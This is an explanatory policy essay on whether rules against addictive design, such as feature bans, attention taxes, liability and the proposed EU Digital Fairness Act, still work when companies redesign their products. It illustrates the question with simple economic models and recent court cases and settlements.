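# Does regulating engagement-driven products work if companies redesign them to keep users hooked?

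## How products hold attention and how companies can answer a rule

Engagement-driven products are digital services that earn more money the more people use them. They include social networks, video sites, many mobile games and some AI chatbots. Companies measure engagement, or how much people use a product, in minutes, sessions, return visits or messages. Lawmakers in Europe and North America have begun to write rules against the designs that keep people on these services, mostly because they worry about children and teenagers. The newest large attempt is the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) includes manipulative interfaces and addictive design among the act's targets.

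Any rule that restricts how products hold attention faces the substitution problem, which is the risk that companies or users replace what the rule restricts and so undo its effect. A company that loses one way of holding attention still has reason to look for another, and a user who finds one app less absorbing can open a different one. How serious this risk is depends on how companies make money from engagement, how they find out what produces it, and what the rule still allows them to do.

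### From minutes to money

Advertising links a company's income to people's time most directly. A social network sells views of advertisements, so its income is the number of views times the average price, and the number of views grows with the time people spend. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from advertising. It showed 14% more ads than a year earlier at a 12% higher average price, which multiplied together account for the 27% growth in its advertising income. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), the finance chief, Susan Li, named two things that drive revenue: delivering "engaging experiences" and making money from the engagement that results. The company can work on either one. For example, it could raise its income by showing more ads in the same half hour, without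 any increase in time spent.

Free-to-play games earn money from purchases inside the game, and longer sessions give players more occasions to buy. Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that hours on the gaming platform rose 91% in a year to 39.6 billion for the quarter, while bookings, roughly what users paid in, rose 70% to $1.92 billion. Bookings came to about five cents an hour, a little less than the year before.

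The link between viewing time and revenue is weakest for subscriptions. An extra hour of viewing brings in no extra fee, and the company earns more when customers renew. Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* describes the aim as pleasing members so that they "stick around longer", and treats engagement as one proxy for the health of the business. Netflix members watched 96 billion hours in the second half of 2025, or about an hour and a half a day for each of the service's roughly 325 million memberships. A subscription service needs people to watch enough to keep paying, but it has less to gain from a fourth hour of viewing in an evening than a company that sells advertisements during that hour.

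Companies run experiments to find out what raises these numbers. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. Suppose a video app gives a million people a red notification badge and another million a grey one. If the red group spends 1% more time in the app over the next fortnight, the badge is almost certainly the cause, because users were assigned at random. The company then adopts the red badge. It can do this without knowing why red works or intending to make users compulsive. Twenty successive 1% gains would increase time in the app by 22%. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Attention is all they need* (2024), Adam Alter described technology companies running "thousands of tests with millions of users" to learn which colours, fonts and sounds hold people's attention best.

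The testing also explains why substitution is a real problem. When a law bans one design, engineers remove it from the list of candidates and keep testing the others against the same measure.

### The designs themselves

Infinite scroll loads new posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so the feed has no natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video without the viewer having to decide whether to keep watching. Notifications reach people who have already left. Some carry real news, such as a message from a friend, while others advertise popular videos. Streaks count the consecutive days on which someone has come back or two friends have exchanged messages, and missing a day resets the count to zero.

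Variable rewards are likes, prizes or good posts that appear at unpredictable intervals, like wins on a slot machine. Esposito and Ferreira (2024), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, attribute their pull to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, which they say responds more strongly to the prospect of a reward than to the reward itself, so people keep seeking rewards after the satisfaction has faded. They trace the wider pattern to the Hook Model, a recipe for habit-forming products from a popular business book. In this model, a trigger such as a notification leads to an action, such as opening the app. The action brings a variable reward, perhaps new likes. The user then invests something, such as a post, and other people's responses to it supply the next trigger.

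Recommender systems, which pick what each user sees next, are the least visible of the main features and possibly the strongest. They usually choose by predicting what will hold the user's attention, and they update that prediction based on what the user watches. Meta attributed a 10% rise in time spent on Threads, its text-based network, to changes to its ranking systems in a single quarter. Such changes don't alter the interface, so a regulator can't detect them by opening the app, as it could with autoplay.

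The fullest catalogue of such features comes from Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*. They define "engagement-prolonging designs" as anything that lengthens visits, makes them more frequent, or draws out more personal data. In the spring and summer of 2024, they posed as a 17-year-old in Europe on the first 17 platforms the European Commission designated as "very large" under EU law, meaning at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They opened accounts, browsed, exchanged messages with a second invented teenager, stayed away for a week to see how the platforms would try to bring them back, and then tried to leave. From the recordings, they identified 63 designs and counted 583 instances across the platforms' apps and websites.

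Designs that hold attention can be grouped by strategy. Some pressure the user with artificial duties and deadlines, and these were the most common, at 34% of the instances in apps. Others lull the user, as autoplay and endless feeds do, entice with rewards and curiosity, or trap. Logging in to TikTok took one step and logging out took five. TikTok's app had 36 of the designs and Apple's App Store had nine. Social media apps averaged 27.5, against about 15 for shopping apps. The business model seems the obvious explanation for that gap, but a comparison of 16 apps cannot rule out that social products have more places to put these designs.

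A count of designs also doesn't measure how many minutes of use each one adds. Chen and colleagues had no access to company data and could not observe ranking or personalisation from outside. Their catalogue does show how many other designs a company can still use if it loses one. They expect particular patterns to come and go while the strategies persist, so they recommend that regulators target the strategies.

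### Four kinds of rule, four kinds of response

A feature ban forbids a named design element, such as autoplay or infinite scroll. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would work partly this way. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it contains a blacklist of deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, which the Commission could add to without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. A feature ban is easy to understand and check, but it doesn't cover designs that aren't on the list.

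A usage limit caps the time people spend on a product, sets a curfew or bars an age group. A company cannot escape the limit by redesigning the product, but the product can be as absorbing as before during the permitted hours.

An outcome duty requires a company to reduce a stated harm but lets it choose how. Britain's Online Safety Act tends toward this approach. Chen and colleagues describe its aim as holding social media companies legally responsible for the safety of their young users. Such a duty covers designs that nobody has yet invented, but it requires someone to measure the harm and show that the product caused it.

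A change to payoffs alters what engagement is worth to the company, through a tax, a charge for harm, or liability in court. Meta's $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over teenagers' mental health, reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), shows how large the sums can get. Nearly every rule carries a penalty for breaking it, but the penalty is a change to payoffs only if the company may keep the feature and pay. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) presents a game-theory model of platforms choosing whether to keep a harmful feature. In the model, no finite fine brings the probability of using the feature exactly to zero, and only removing the option does. This supports bans where any use at all is intolerable, but most legislators would be satisfied with a fine that left infinite scroll running on one service in a thousand.

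Now suppose that a law bans autoplay and a video company has to respond.

A company might make a real change, such as removing autoplay and leaving the rest of the app as it was, so that people stop watching sooner. Or it might choose nominal compliance, which meets the wording of the rule but leaves the conduct at issue largely unchanged. For example, it could put the next video behind a full-screen button that people will press by accident. Some products already give users a control and then undo it, even when no law has prompted them to. Chen and colleagues found that YouTube let users hide its short videos but restored them after 30 days. Sibony and colleagues list among the Digital Fairness Act's provisions a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital chapter, so the drafters evidently expected companies to try this kind of thing.

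The company might also use offsetting redesign, a change that wins back engagement lost to the rule. For example, it could remove autoplay in good faith but send more notifications. Both steps are lawful, and an anti-circumvention clause may not cover them because the company has fully complied with the autoplay rule. Finally, displacement occurs when users move their time from the restricted product to an unrestricted one, which requires no decision by the company.

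These responses can occur together, and detecting each one takes different evidence. An inspector can find nominal compliance by using the app. Offsetting redesign shows up in the company's own records of design changes and time spent. Displacement appears only in data that follow the same people across several products, so researchers who study one app will mistake it for success.

### A company with two features

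A small example shows when offsetting redesign undoes a rule. A company sets the strength of two features, say autoplay at *a* and notifications at *b*, and engagement is *M* = *a* + *b*. Strengthening them costs money through engineers' time, irritated users and complaints. The total cost is ½(*a*² + *b*²), so each further unit of a feature costs more than the one before, and at strength 4 a small increase costs 4 per unit. The company raises each feature until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. In all three cases below, it settles on *a* = *b* = 4, so *M* = 8. Then a law bans *a*.

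When the features are independent, profit is 4*M* − ½(*a*² + *b*²), and each unit of engagement is worth 4 regardless of the total. The company could respond to the ban by increasing notifications (*b*), but it had already set them at the most profitable level, and the ban changes neither their value nor their cost. So *b* stays at 4, and engagement falls to 4.

With substitutes, profit is 12*M* − ½*M*² − ½(*a*² + *b*²). A further unit of engagement is now worth 12 − *M*, which shrinks as engagement grows, much as the fourth hour of viewing matters less to a subscription service than the first. Before the ban, that value is 12 − 8 = 4, equal to the cost. Banning *a* cuts *M* to 4, where a further unit is worth 8 but still costs 4. The company therefore strengthens *b* until the value of a further unit, 12 − *b*, equals its cost, *b*, which happens at *b* = 6. Engagement ends at 6, so redesign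 recovers 2 of the 4 units lost to the ban.

When the features are complements, profit is 2*M* + ½*ab* − ½(*a*² + *b*²). The middle term is the money the features earn only together, as when a notification brings someone back to a feed that keeps them there. An extra unit of *b* earns 2 + ½*a*, which is 4 when *a* is 4 and 2 after the ban removes *a*. Because the feed is now duller, some notifications no longer earn back their cost, and the company cuts *b* to 2. Engagement falls to 2, which is lower than if the company had left *b* unchanged after the ban.

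| Features | *b* after the ban | *M* after the ban | Profit before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 4 | 16 → 8 |
| Substitutes | 6 | 6 | 48 → 36 |
| Complements | 2 | 2 | 8 → 2 |

So redesign does not necessarily cancel a rule's effect, even when the company can change everything else and cares only about profit. If the features are substitutes, the company could restore engagement to 8 by raising *b* to 8, but it would earn 32 instead of 36 because the last minutes cost more to win back than they are worth. How much of a ban's effect survives depends on how the remaining features interact with the banned one, which is an empirical question.

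There is some reason to think that real features are often complements. Sinders and Gad el Rab (2026), in *Exploratory study of Addicting Design*, a report for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, argue that such features are addictive because several occur together. Chen and colleagues recorded chains of such features. On LinkedIn, an unread badge led to a prompt to congratulate a contact, then to a ready-written message, which set off an alert on the other person's phone. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses a formal model to show that the effect of autoplay depends on the content it serves, just as refilling a guest's bowl makes more difference with crisps than with salad. But these are descriptions and models, and none of them tested how a company responds when a feature is removed. Sinders and Gad el Rab conclude that the combination might make regulation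 harder, because some of its ingredients, such as the fear of missing out, come partly from users' feelings about the content or their community and not from the design alone. The example suggests a more hopeful reading, in which removing one feature weakens the others.

It also leaves out the possibility that a ban might lead the company to look for new features, because the company chooses only between two it already knows. Suppose that in the substitutes case a third feature exists that costs the same as the others, but finding it takes research. Finding it would raise profit by 6 before the ban (from 48 to 54) and by 12 after it (from 36 back to 48). Research costing 10 would therefore be worth funding only after the ban. If the research succeeds, engagement returns to 8, and the ban has changed only the method the company uses. With independent features, the discovery is worth 8 with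 or without the ban, so the ban adds no incentive to search.

The company in the example also has no competitors. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models a rival app that switches to highly addictive content, and finds that Instagram might respond by showing so few ads that people use it more than before. Rules that apply to one company but not another could lead to the same kind of competition.

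### What it would mean for a rule to work

*M* stands for quantity of use. Reducing time spent is the simplest aim a rule might have, and the easiest to measure. But few people object to time spent as such, and an hour on a video call with a grandmother adds as much to *M* as an hour of scrolling at two in the morning.

A second aim is to reduce compulsive use, which people try to stop and cannot. This is harder to measure because "digital addiction" has no agreed definition or diagnostic criteria, as Sinders and Gad el Rab point out, although researchers have studied "problematic usage of the internet" for more than twenty years. Regret is a workable substitute. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots, found that people were more likely to regret staying on an app when it had pushed content it had selected for them. After a ban on autoplay,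 someone might therefore watch for just as long but regret less of it, and the ban would look like a failure in a study that measured only viewing time.

Most supporters of these laws want better wellbeing, meaning mood, sleep, schoolwork and friendships, but this is the outcome designers control least directly. People can spend less time on an app without their wellbeing improving if what replaces it is no better. Some of the designs also give people something they value, such as a reminder of a friend's birthday or the pleasure of keeping up a streak. Chen and colleagues call these designs "gray patterns". Removing them takes those benefits away, and measuring only time spent would miss this loss.

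The European proposal focuses more on the quality of users' choices than on how much time they spend. Sibony and colleagues note that it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the term in EU consumer law for a choice that traders may not unfairly distort. A regulator could then win a case by showing that a design had distorted the decision to stay, without showing that anyone's time on the service had fallen.

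## The case for changing what companies are paid for

Winning a lawsuit over one design would remove that design without making attention any less profitable. Some economists and lawyers therefore argue that companies will keep getting around rules on features as long as attention remains as profitable. A legislature can take years to pass a law naming a design that engineers can replace in weeks. If the law instead makes an extra minute of use worth less to the company, the company has less reason to look for a replacement, and nobody has to guess what the replacement might be.

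In the earlier example, a company sets autoplay at *a* and notifications at *b*, and the two are substitutes. Banning autoplay cut engagement from 8 to 6 but doubled the value of discovering a new feature, from 6 to 12. If the law instead allows both features but charges the company 3 for each unit of engagement, profit becomes 9*M* − ½*M*² − ½(*a*² + *b*²), and the company turns both features down from 4 to 3. Engagement falls to 6, as it did under the ban. But a third feature would now raise profit only from 27 to about 30.4, so the company would drop research costing 4 or 5 that it would have funded with no rule. If it found the feature by chance, engagement would rise to 6.75, compared with 8 under the ban.

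A charge changes the design only if it grows when the company holds people longer or harms them more, and shrinks when the company stops. If the government took a third of the company's profit, the most profitable settings would still be 4 and 4. A fixed fine for past conduct wouldn't change them either.

### A charge that companies escaped by redesigning

Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy shows a charge of this kind working. The government announced it in March 2016 and began collecting it in April 2018. Manufacturers and importers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 24p a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more. A 1.5-litre bottle of a drink with 10 grams incurred a levy of 36p. Cutting the sugar to 7.9 grams saved 9p, and cutting it to 4.9 grams saved the full 36p.

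Many companies changed their recipes, often before the levy began. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the Announcement and Implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, tracked drinks on supermarket websites. They estimated that by February 2019 about 15% of the drinks the levy could cover had more than 5 grams of sugar, compared with 49% if earlier trends had continued. Pell, Mytton and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Soft Drinks Purchased by British Households*, found that a year into the levy households were buying about 10% less sugar in soft drinks, or 30 grams less a week, without buying a smaller volume of drinks.

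This was offsetting redesign of the kind the government wanted. Companies replaced sugar with sweeteners, kept their customers and avoided the levy. A drinks company could avoid it only by selling something with less sugar, and Coca-Cola, which kept the recipe of its original cola, paid it. By contrast, a company that replaces autoplay with notifications may bring back the harm along with the time users spend on its product.

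Sugar suits a levy unusually well because a laboratory can measure it without the manufacturer's help, a gram in one brand is much like a gram in another, and people will still buy a drink with most of the sugar removed. The levy also depended on sugar content, which gave companies a reason to change their recipes that a flat tax on every litre would not have given. Minutes of use seem much more like litres than sugar, so a flat tax on them may not give companies a reason to redesign their products either.

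A charge on engagement would need something to measure, as a sugar tax measures sugar. A regulator could use company logs to count minutes of use after midnight or notifications, but some people work nights and some notifications are messages from family. Regretted minutes come closest to the harm, and the analysis of smartphone screenshots showed that researchers can measure regret. But regret depends on the person as well as the product, and a company charged on the basis of a survey would have good reason to try to influence the answers. None of these measures has all of sugar's advantages. The charge would have to use a rough proxy, and companies would redesign their products to lower the proxy, whether or not that reduced the harm.

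### Taxing captured attention

In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) propose a Pigouvian tax on attention, which would charge a business for harm that its sales do to outsiders, as a pollution tax does. In their model, the platform sells attention to the advertiser, so the user is an outsider to the sale even though the attention is hers. The ideal tax rate is the difference between what another unit of attention costs society and what it costs the platform. If capturing one more hour costs the platform 2 cents and costs society 6 cents in total, the rate should be 4 cents.

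Nobody knows the correct rate. Belgroun and colleagues accept that psychological harms are hard to price, and that setting the rate would also mean subtracting benefits such as access to information. They point out that many countries tax carbon even though economists still dispute how much damage it does. The comparison only partly supports their case, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the damage from an hour of video varies.

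They therefore turn to a formula by Carnovale and Ramirez that doesn't require an estimate of harm. If user *i* spends time *x*ᵢ on a platform, the platform owes nothing for that user up to a threshold *x̄*, and owes *f*(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) beyond it. Its total bill is the sum of these amounts over all users in the country. The function *f* is based on the revenue that extra time brings in.

Suppose the threshold is one hour a day, and a platform earns 10 cents an hour from advertising and is charged 10 cents for each hour above the threshold. Someone who spends three hours a day brings in 30 cents and costs the platform 20 cents in tax, so the last two hours earn it nothing. The company might then stop sending that person notifications as they near the hour, as Carnovale and Ramirez hope. It would still have reason to encourage someone who spends 40 minutes a day to spend 60. Tying the charge to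 revenue also limits the platform's ability to avoid it by showing more advertisements in less time, because the rate would rise with revenue.

Belgroun and colleagues add a second charge to the formula, on notifications above a set number per user. The company would pay both charges, but advertisers would bear part of the cost through higher prices. Their share would depend on how readily the company and advertisers each cut back. Only the company has a full record of minutes and notifications, so a tax office would have to audit its logs.

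The rules on who owes the tax could also create loopholes. If only platforms above a certain size must pay, small but highly addictive apps would be exempt, and a large company could split one app into several. Belgroun and colleagues think even splitting an app would have some benefit, because changing apps gives people a natural place to stop. But if the time threshold applies to each platform separately, a teenager could spend 59 minutes on each of five apps without any company owing tax. And if the tax rose with the number of advertisements, companies might concentrate them on the people who click most. Belgroun and colleagues knew of no country with such a tax when they wrote. Uganda began taxing social media in 2018, but it charged users and, by their account, aimed the tax more at critics of the government than at improving wellbeing.

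A tax on minutes also falls on time that people value. An hour of a good physics course on YouTube counts the same as an hour of short clips, and a housebound man who talks to his family all evening is over the threshold. Unlike a ban, a tax lets the hour continue if someone thinks it worth 10 cents. That only partly answers the objection, because the company weighs the tax against its advertising income and doesn't see what the hour was worth to the user. Belgroun and colleagues would instead grade products' practices on an "Attention Harvesting Scale" and tax them by grade. That would spare the physics course if the grading were fine enough, but officials would have to judge designs product by product and keep the list current, which is much of the work the tax was meant to avoid.

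### Subscriptions and competition

A government could tax digital advertising instead of attention. Belgroun and colleagues cite the economists Acemoglu and Johnson, who want such a tax to push companies towards other business models, such as subscriptions. The tax would reduce what companies earn from each minute of use, but not what they earn from monthly fees.

Subscription companies also need to keep users, and one that treats viewing hours as a proxy for the health of its business, as Netflix does, may still design its product to increase them. Streaks may be even more useful to a business that fears cancellation than to one that sells advertisements. But among the heaviest users, where the worst overuse happens, more viewing does not reliably improve retention, and keeping a member up until two in the morning may even make her cancel. She also decides whether to renew when a bill arrives,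 usually in a calmer state than halfway through a feed. A shift to subscriptions would therefore probably weaken the incentive to get a fourth hour of use from someone in a day, but companies would still want her to come back daily. It would also leave people who can't pay with advertising-funded products, and Belgroun and colleagues already worry that undisturbed attention is becoming something people have to buy.

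Competition law offers another route. *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* (Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein, 2022) argues that lower barriers to entry would lead some companies to compete by offering safer platforms. At present, a user who dislikes her social network's feed has no comparable alternative if all her friends are there, and the network loses little by ignoring her. If she had alternatives, the network could lose users by making its design unpleasant or compulsive.

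They also want courts to measure harm differently. American antitrust law protects consumer welfare, and courts often use output as a stand-in for it, assuming that people buy more of what does them good. Rosenquist and colleagues reject that assumption for addictive products. Sales of the painkiller OxyContin may rise because more surgical patients are getting relief or because more people are addicted, and we can't tell which from the total. Under their proposal, a platform defending a merger would have to show evidence that users were better off afterwards, not just that they spent more time on its apps.

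The point about output seems right, and courts could adopt it without a new statute. The prediction about safer platforms is less certain, partly because of the article's own account of addiction. Rosenquist and colleagues distinguish the "long-run self", who would like to quit, from the "short-run self", who makes many of the choices, which the long-run self later regrets. If the short-run self also picks the app, a new competitor does best by making its app harder to put down, as some models of competing platforms predict. Competition would favour safety mainly where someone chooses in advance, such as a parent setting up a child's first phone.

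### Making companies pay for harm

Under liability, a company pays for the harm itself rather than for a proxy such as minutes of use. A court sets damages after an injury, so the company can reduce what it owes through any redesign that injures fewer people. American courts began to test this approach on social media in 2026.

The first such case to reach a verdict, in Los Angeles, concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM. She said that she had been hooked on social media since childhood and that her mental health had suffered as a result. Because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what users post, the plaintiffs concentrated on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). On 25 March the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube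 had been a substantial factor in harming her. Good Morning America reported that the jurors also found that the companies had failed to warn of dangers, and that they split ten to two on every question. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Of the total, Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

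In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", an argument that plaintiffs will always have to overcome. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case brought by the state, which ABC News reported Meta would also contest. The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last defendant, settled with two teenagers on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

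A single $6 million award is small for these companies. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) set it beside annual capital spending of more than $100 billion at each of them. At the pace of its second quarter of 2026, Meta takes in its $4.2 million share about every nine minutes. But the Los Angeles case was the first of thousands, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) noted, and a thousand awards of that size would cost Meta $4.2 billion. The expected cost per user matters most for product design. If one young user in a million won such an award, the average cost would be $4.20 per young user, and a feature that earned less than that from each of them would lose money. The incentive to change a design depends on how often injured people sue and win, and on whether the change would visibly improve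 the company's chances in court. Both are unclear after one contested verdict and several private settlements.

The verdict awarded money, but the design changes that can be traced to litigation come from Meta's settlement with state attorneys general on 26 August, less than ten days into a separate trial in Oakland. The Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) lists the main terms. Minors are limited to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with forced pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. The apps block them from midnight to 6 a.m. and send no push notifications during school hours. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, add that Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed, hide their like counts by default and open its internal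 data to an independent auditor. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media credited both the trial evidence and a pending California bill, so litigation may not have produced these changes alone.

Of the $17.1 billion in the agreement, Meta must pay $12 billion whatever happens. A separate deal with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Colorado will receive its share over nine years. If every state is on that schedule, the guaranteed part is about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of Meta's current revenue. More importantly, the guaranteed part doesn't depend on how Meta designs its apps from now on, so, like the fixed fine in the example, it gives Meta no reason to make a feed less absorbing. Fear of a larger judgment got Meta to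 sign, but the restraints on it now are ordinary usage limits and feature rules.

Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable terms, in which case the daily limit drops to an hour on each platform. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta explained that it wants common terms because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". TikTok's September settlement with Alabama has a similar clause, which adds $183.8 million to the initial $116.2 million if enough other states settle. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls Meta's clause a bounty paid to state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. These clauses change the states' incentives rather than the companies': states earn more if further companies or states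 sign up, but nothing extra if teenagers end up better off. As Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix, Meta's agreement does not address infinite scroll, one of the two features at the centre of the Los Angeles case.

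## The case for banning features and updating the list

A legislature that objects to infinite scroll can ban it without waiting for a jury or a settlement. Supporters of this approach expect companies to redesign their products in response, since that is the purpose of the ban. They object only when the new design has the same effect as the old one. They blame that on how the rule was drafted, which a better definition, a faster update or a clause against evasion could fix.

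Supporters of banning features can accept most of the economists' argument about incentives. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, write that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem" from engagement-driven business models. Advocates of an attention tax would respond by changing the business model. Albert, Sax and Helberger would instead extend consumer law to the full range of unfair digital practices and update it as those practices change. Their brief for the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, calls for a blacklist of unacceptable designs, including addictive ones.

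### What the European proposal would do

The Digital Fairness Act is the most developed attempt at such a law. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 with a regulation. Each member state had to turn the directive into national law, whereas the regulation would apply directly in all 27. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives the directive's age as one reason for the change, since lawmakers designed it for a market without an attention economy or in-app purchases. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog gives more weight to enforcement. The Commission wants to pursue some infringements itself, and it can enforce only provisions that apply directly.

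Article 10 of the proposal contains a general ban on traders designing or running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act, the EU's existing law on online platforms, has similar wording, but it covers only platforms and excludes practices that consumer law already governs. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including a meditation app or a streaming service. Under the proposal, continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision, so a design that manipulates people into staying could break the rule even if they buy nothing.

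Article 10 also refers to the blacklist. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten entries, including fake notifications. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. A regulator who finds one of these doesn't have to show that it misled anybody. Most of the reported entries concern buying and refusing, and only a few, such as fake notifications, are ways of holding attention.

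The Commission could add to the blacklist by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law under a power the legislature has granted. The EU treaties reserve the essential parts for the legislature. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object to a delegated act or withdraw the power. Under the 2005 directive, only the legislature could change the blacklist.

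Article 17 takes a gentler approach to addictive features. Services would have to let adults switch off those that are, in Stanciuc's summary, "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks among the features Article 17 recognises. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report on the draft, adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. That description would presumably cover an alert about a popular video but not an alert that a friend has replied.

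Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that "addictive design" had never before appeared in the binding articles of an EU legislative text, as opposed to its preamble. The term is now in the proposed Digital Fairness Act and in the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children that the Commission published in September. The Digital Fairness Act also has rules for children, including a ban on selling them loot boxes, the randomised rewards found in many video games.

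The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect consumers across much of the Union. For Meta, the maximum would be about $14.6 billion, based on its annualized turnover from the second quarter of 2026. When national authorities pursue a case together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the law entered into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for redesigning interfaces across the consumer internet.

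### One redesign under three kinds of drafting

Suppose a law forbids autoplay, defined as starting another video without an action by the user. A video company removes autoplay and introduces "mixtapes". Its software picks forty clips for each viewer and joins them into a single hour-long video. The viewer presses play once, and no other video starts until the hour is over.

A closed list, which only the legislature can change, does not cover the mixtape. The company complies with the definition while still giving viewers an hour of clips they didn't choose one by one. Amending the law would take years. The Commission published its review of the gaps in EU consumer law in October 2024 and took another 25 months to propose this Act, which must still be negotiated. The drafters could have used a wider definition, such as "continuous playback of items the user has not selected individually".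 That would cover the mixtape, but also an internet radio station and a concert recording divided into tracks.

If officials can update the list of banned features, a company can use a new feature such as the mixtape only until they add it. How long they take affects whether the company would bother to invent it. In the earlier example of two features that substitute for each other, banning autoplay raised the value of discovering a third feature to 12. Suppose that value is 12 a year and the research costs 10, so the company breaks even after ten months. If the Commission lists mixtapes after six months, the company has earned 6 and lost 4 overall. If the Commission takes 18 months, the company has earned 18, a profit of 8, and has reason to start on the next idea.

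Ten months looks optimistic, because the Commission would have to notice the feature, gather evidence, consult, draft the act and wait for Parliament and the Council to consider it. It could save time by listing strategies instead of individual patterns, as Chen and colleagues recommended. An entry for "removing the points at which a viewer would otherwise choose whether to continue" would cover mixtapes before anyone had built one. But it would be harder to apply, because people could disagree about whether a design fitted it.

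A general clause forbids designs by their purpose or effect, so it covers the mixtape from launch. But a regulator has to prove that the design breaks the rule. If the clause covers features that a company could reasonably foresee would encourage compulsive use, the company's own A/B tests may be the best evidence. Suppose they showed that mixtapes kept many people watching past the bedtime they had set in the app. The company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this, even if its engineers had only wanted a smoother product. It could still argue that people stayed because they liked the clips, and the lack of an agreed definition of digital addiction would help that argument.

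Experience with general clauses is discouraging. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, thinks existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already. The practices have spread anyway, because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case through complex legal assessments. She therefore welcomes the blacklist. A blacklist and a general clause work better together than either does alone, because clear entries take little work to enforce against known designs and a general clause lets regulators act against new ones.

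The European proposal combines them, but it would ban the mixtape only if a regulator could show that it was manipulative. Because the mixtape encourages compulsive use, the company would have to let viewers turn it off and watch the hour as separate clips.

The wording also doesn't adequately cover recommender systems. If the company abandoned mixtapes and instead got better at predicting which clip would keep each viewer watching, its interface would look the same as before. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* recommends that legal definitions cover algorithmic systems as well as interface designs. Such definitions would formally cover this change, but a regulator would still have to distinguish a recommendation that exploits someone from one that suits her.

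### How far the Commission's powers should reach

Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the list through delegated acts, but object that the proposal places it in Articles 10 and 17, which limits it to digital practices. They would move it to Article 5, so that the Commission could update the whole blacklist, including entries on conduct in shops and on doorsteps. The move would make little difference for social media, where almost everything at issue happens on a screen. It would matter more for practices that occur both online and offline, such as a game that sells random rewards in its app and in sealed packets at a newsagent's.

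A harder question is how much a delegated act may change. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether a new outright prohibition alters an essential element of the law. Adding a new kind of fake notification to a list that already bans fake notifications should be safe. But if Parliament and the Council adopt the off switch for infinite scroll, and the Commission decides three years later to ban infinite scroll for everyone, companies would argue that the legislature had considered the feature and chosen a milder rule. They might well win. Updating the list is therefore better suited to covering new versions of practices lawmakers have already banned than to strengthening a rule that proved too weak.

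### What an anti-circumvention clause catches

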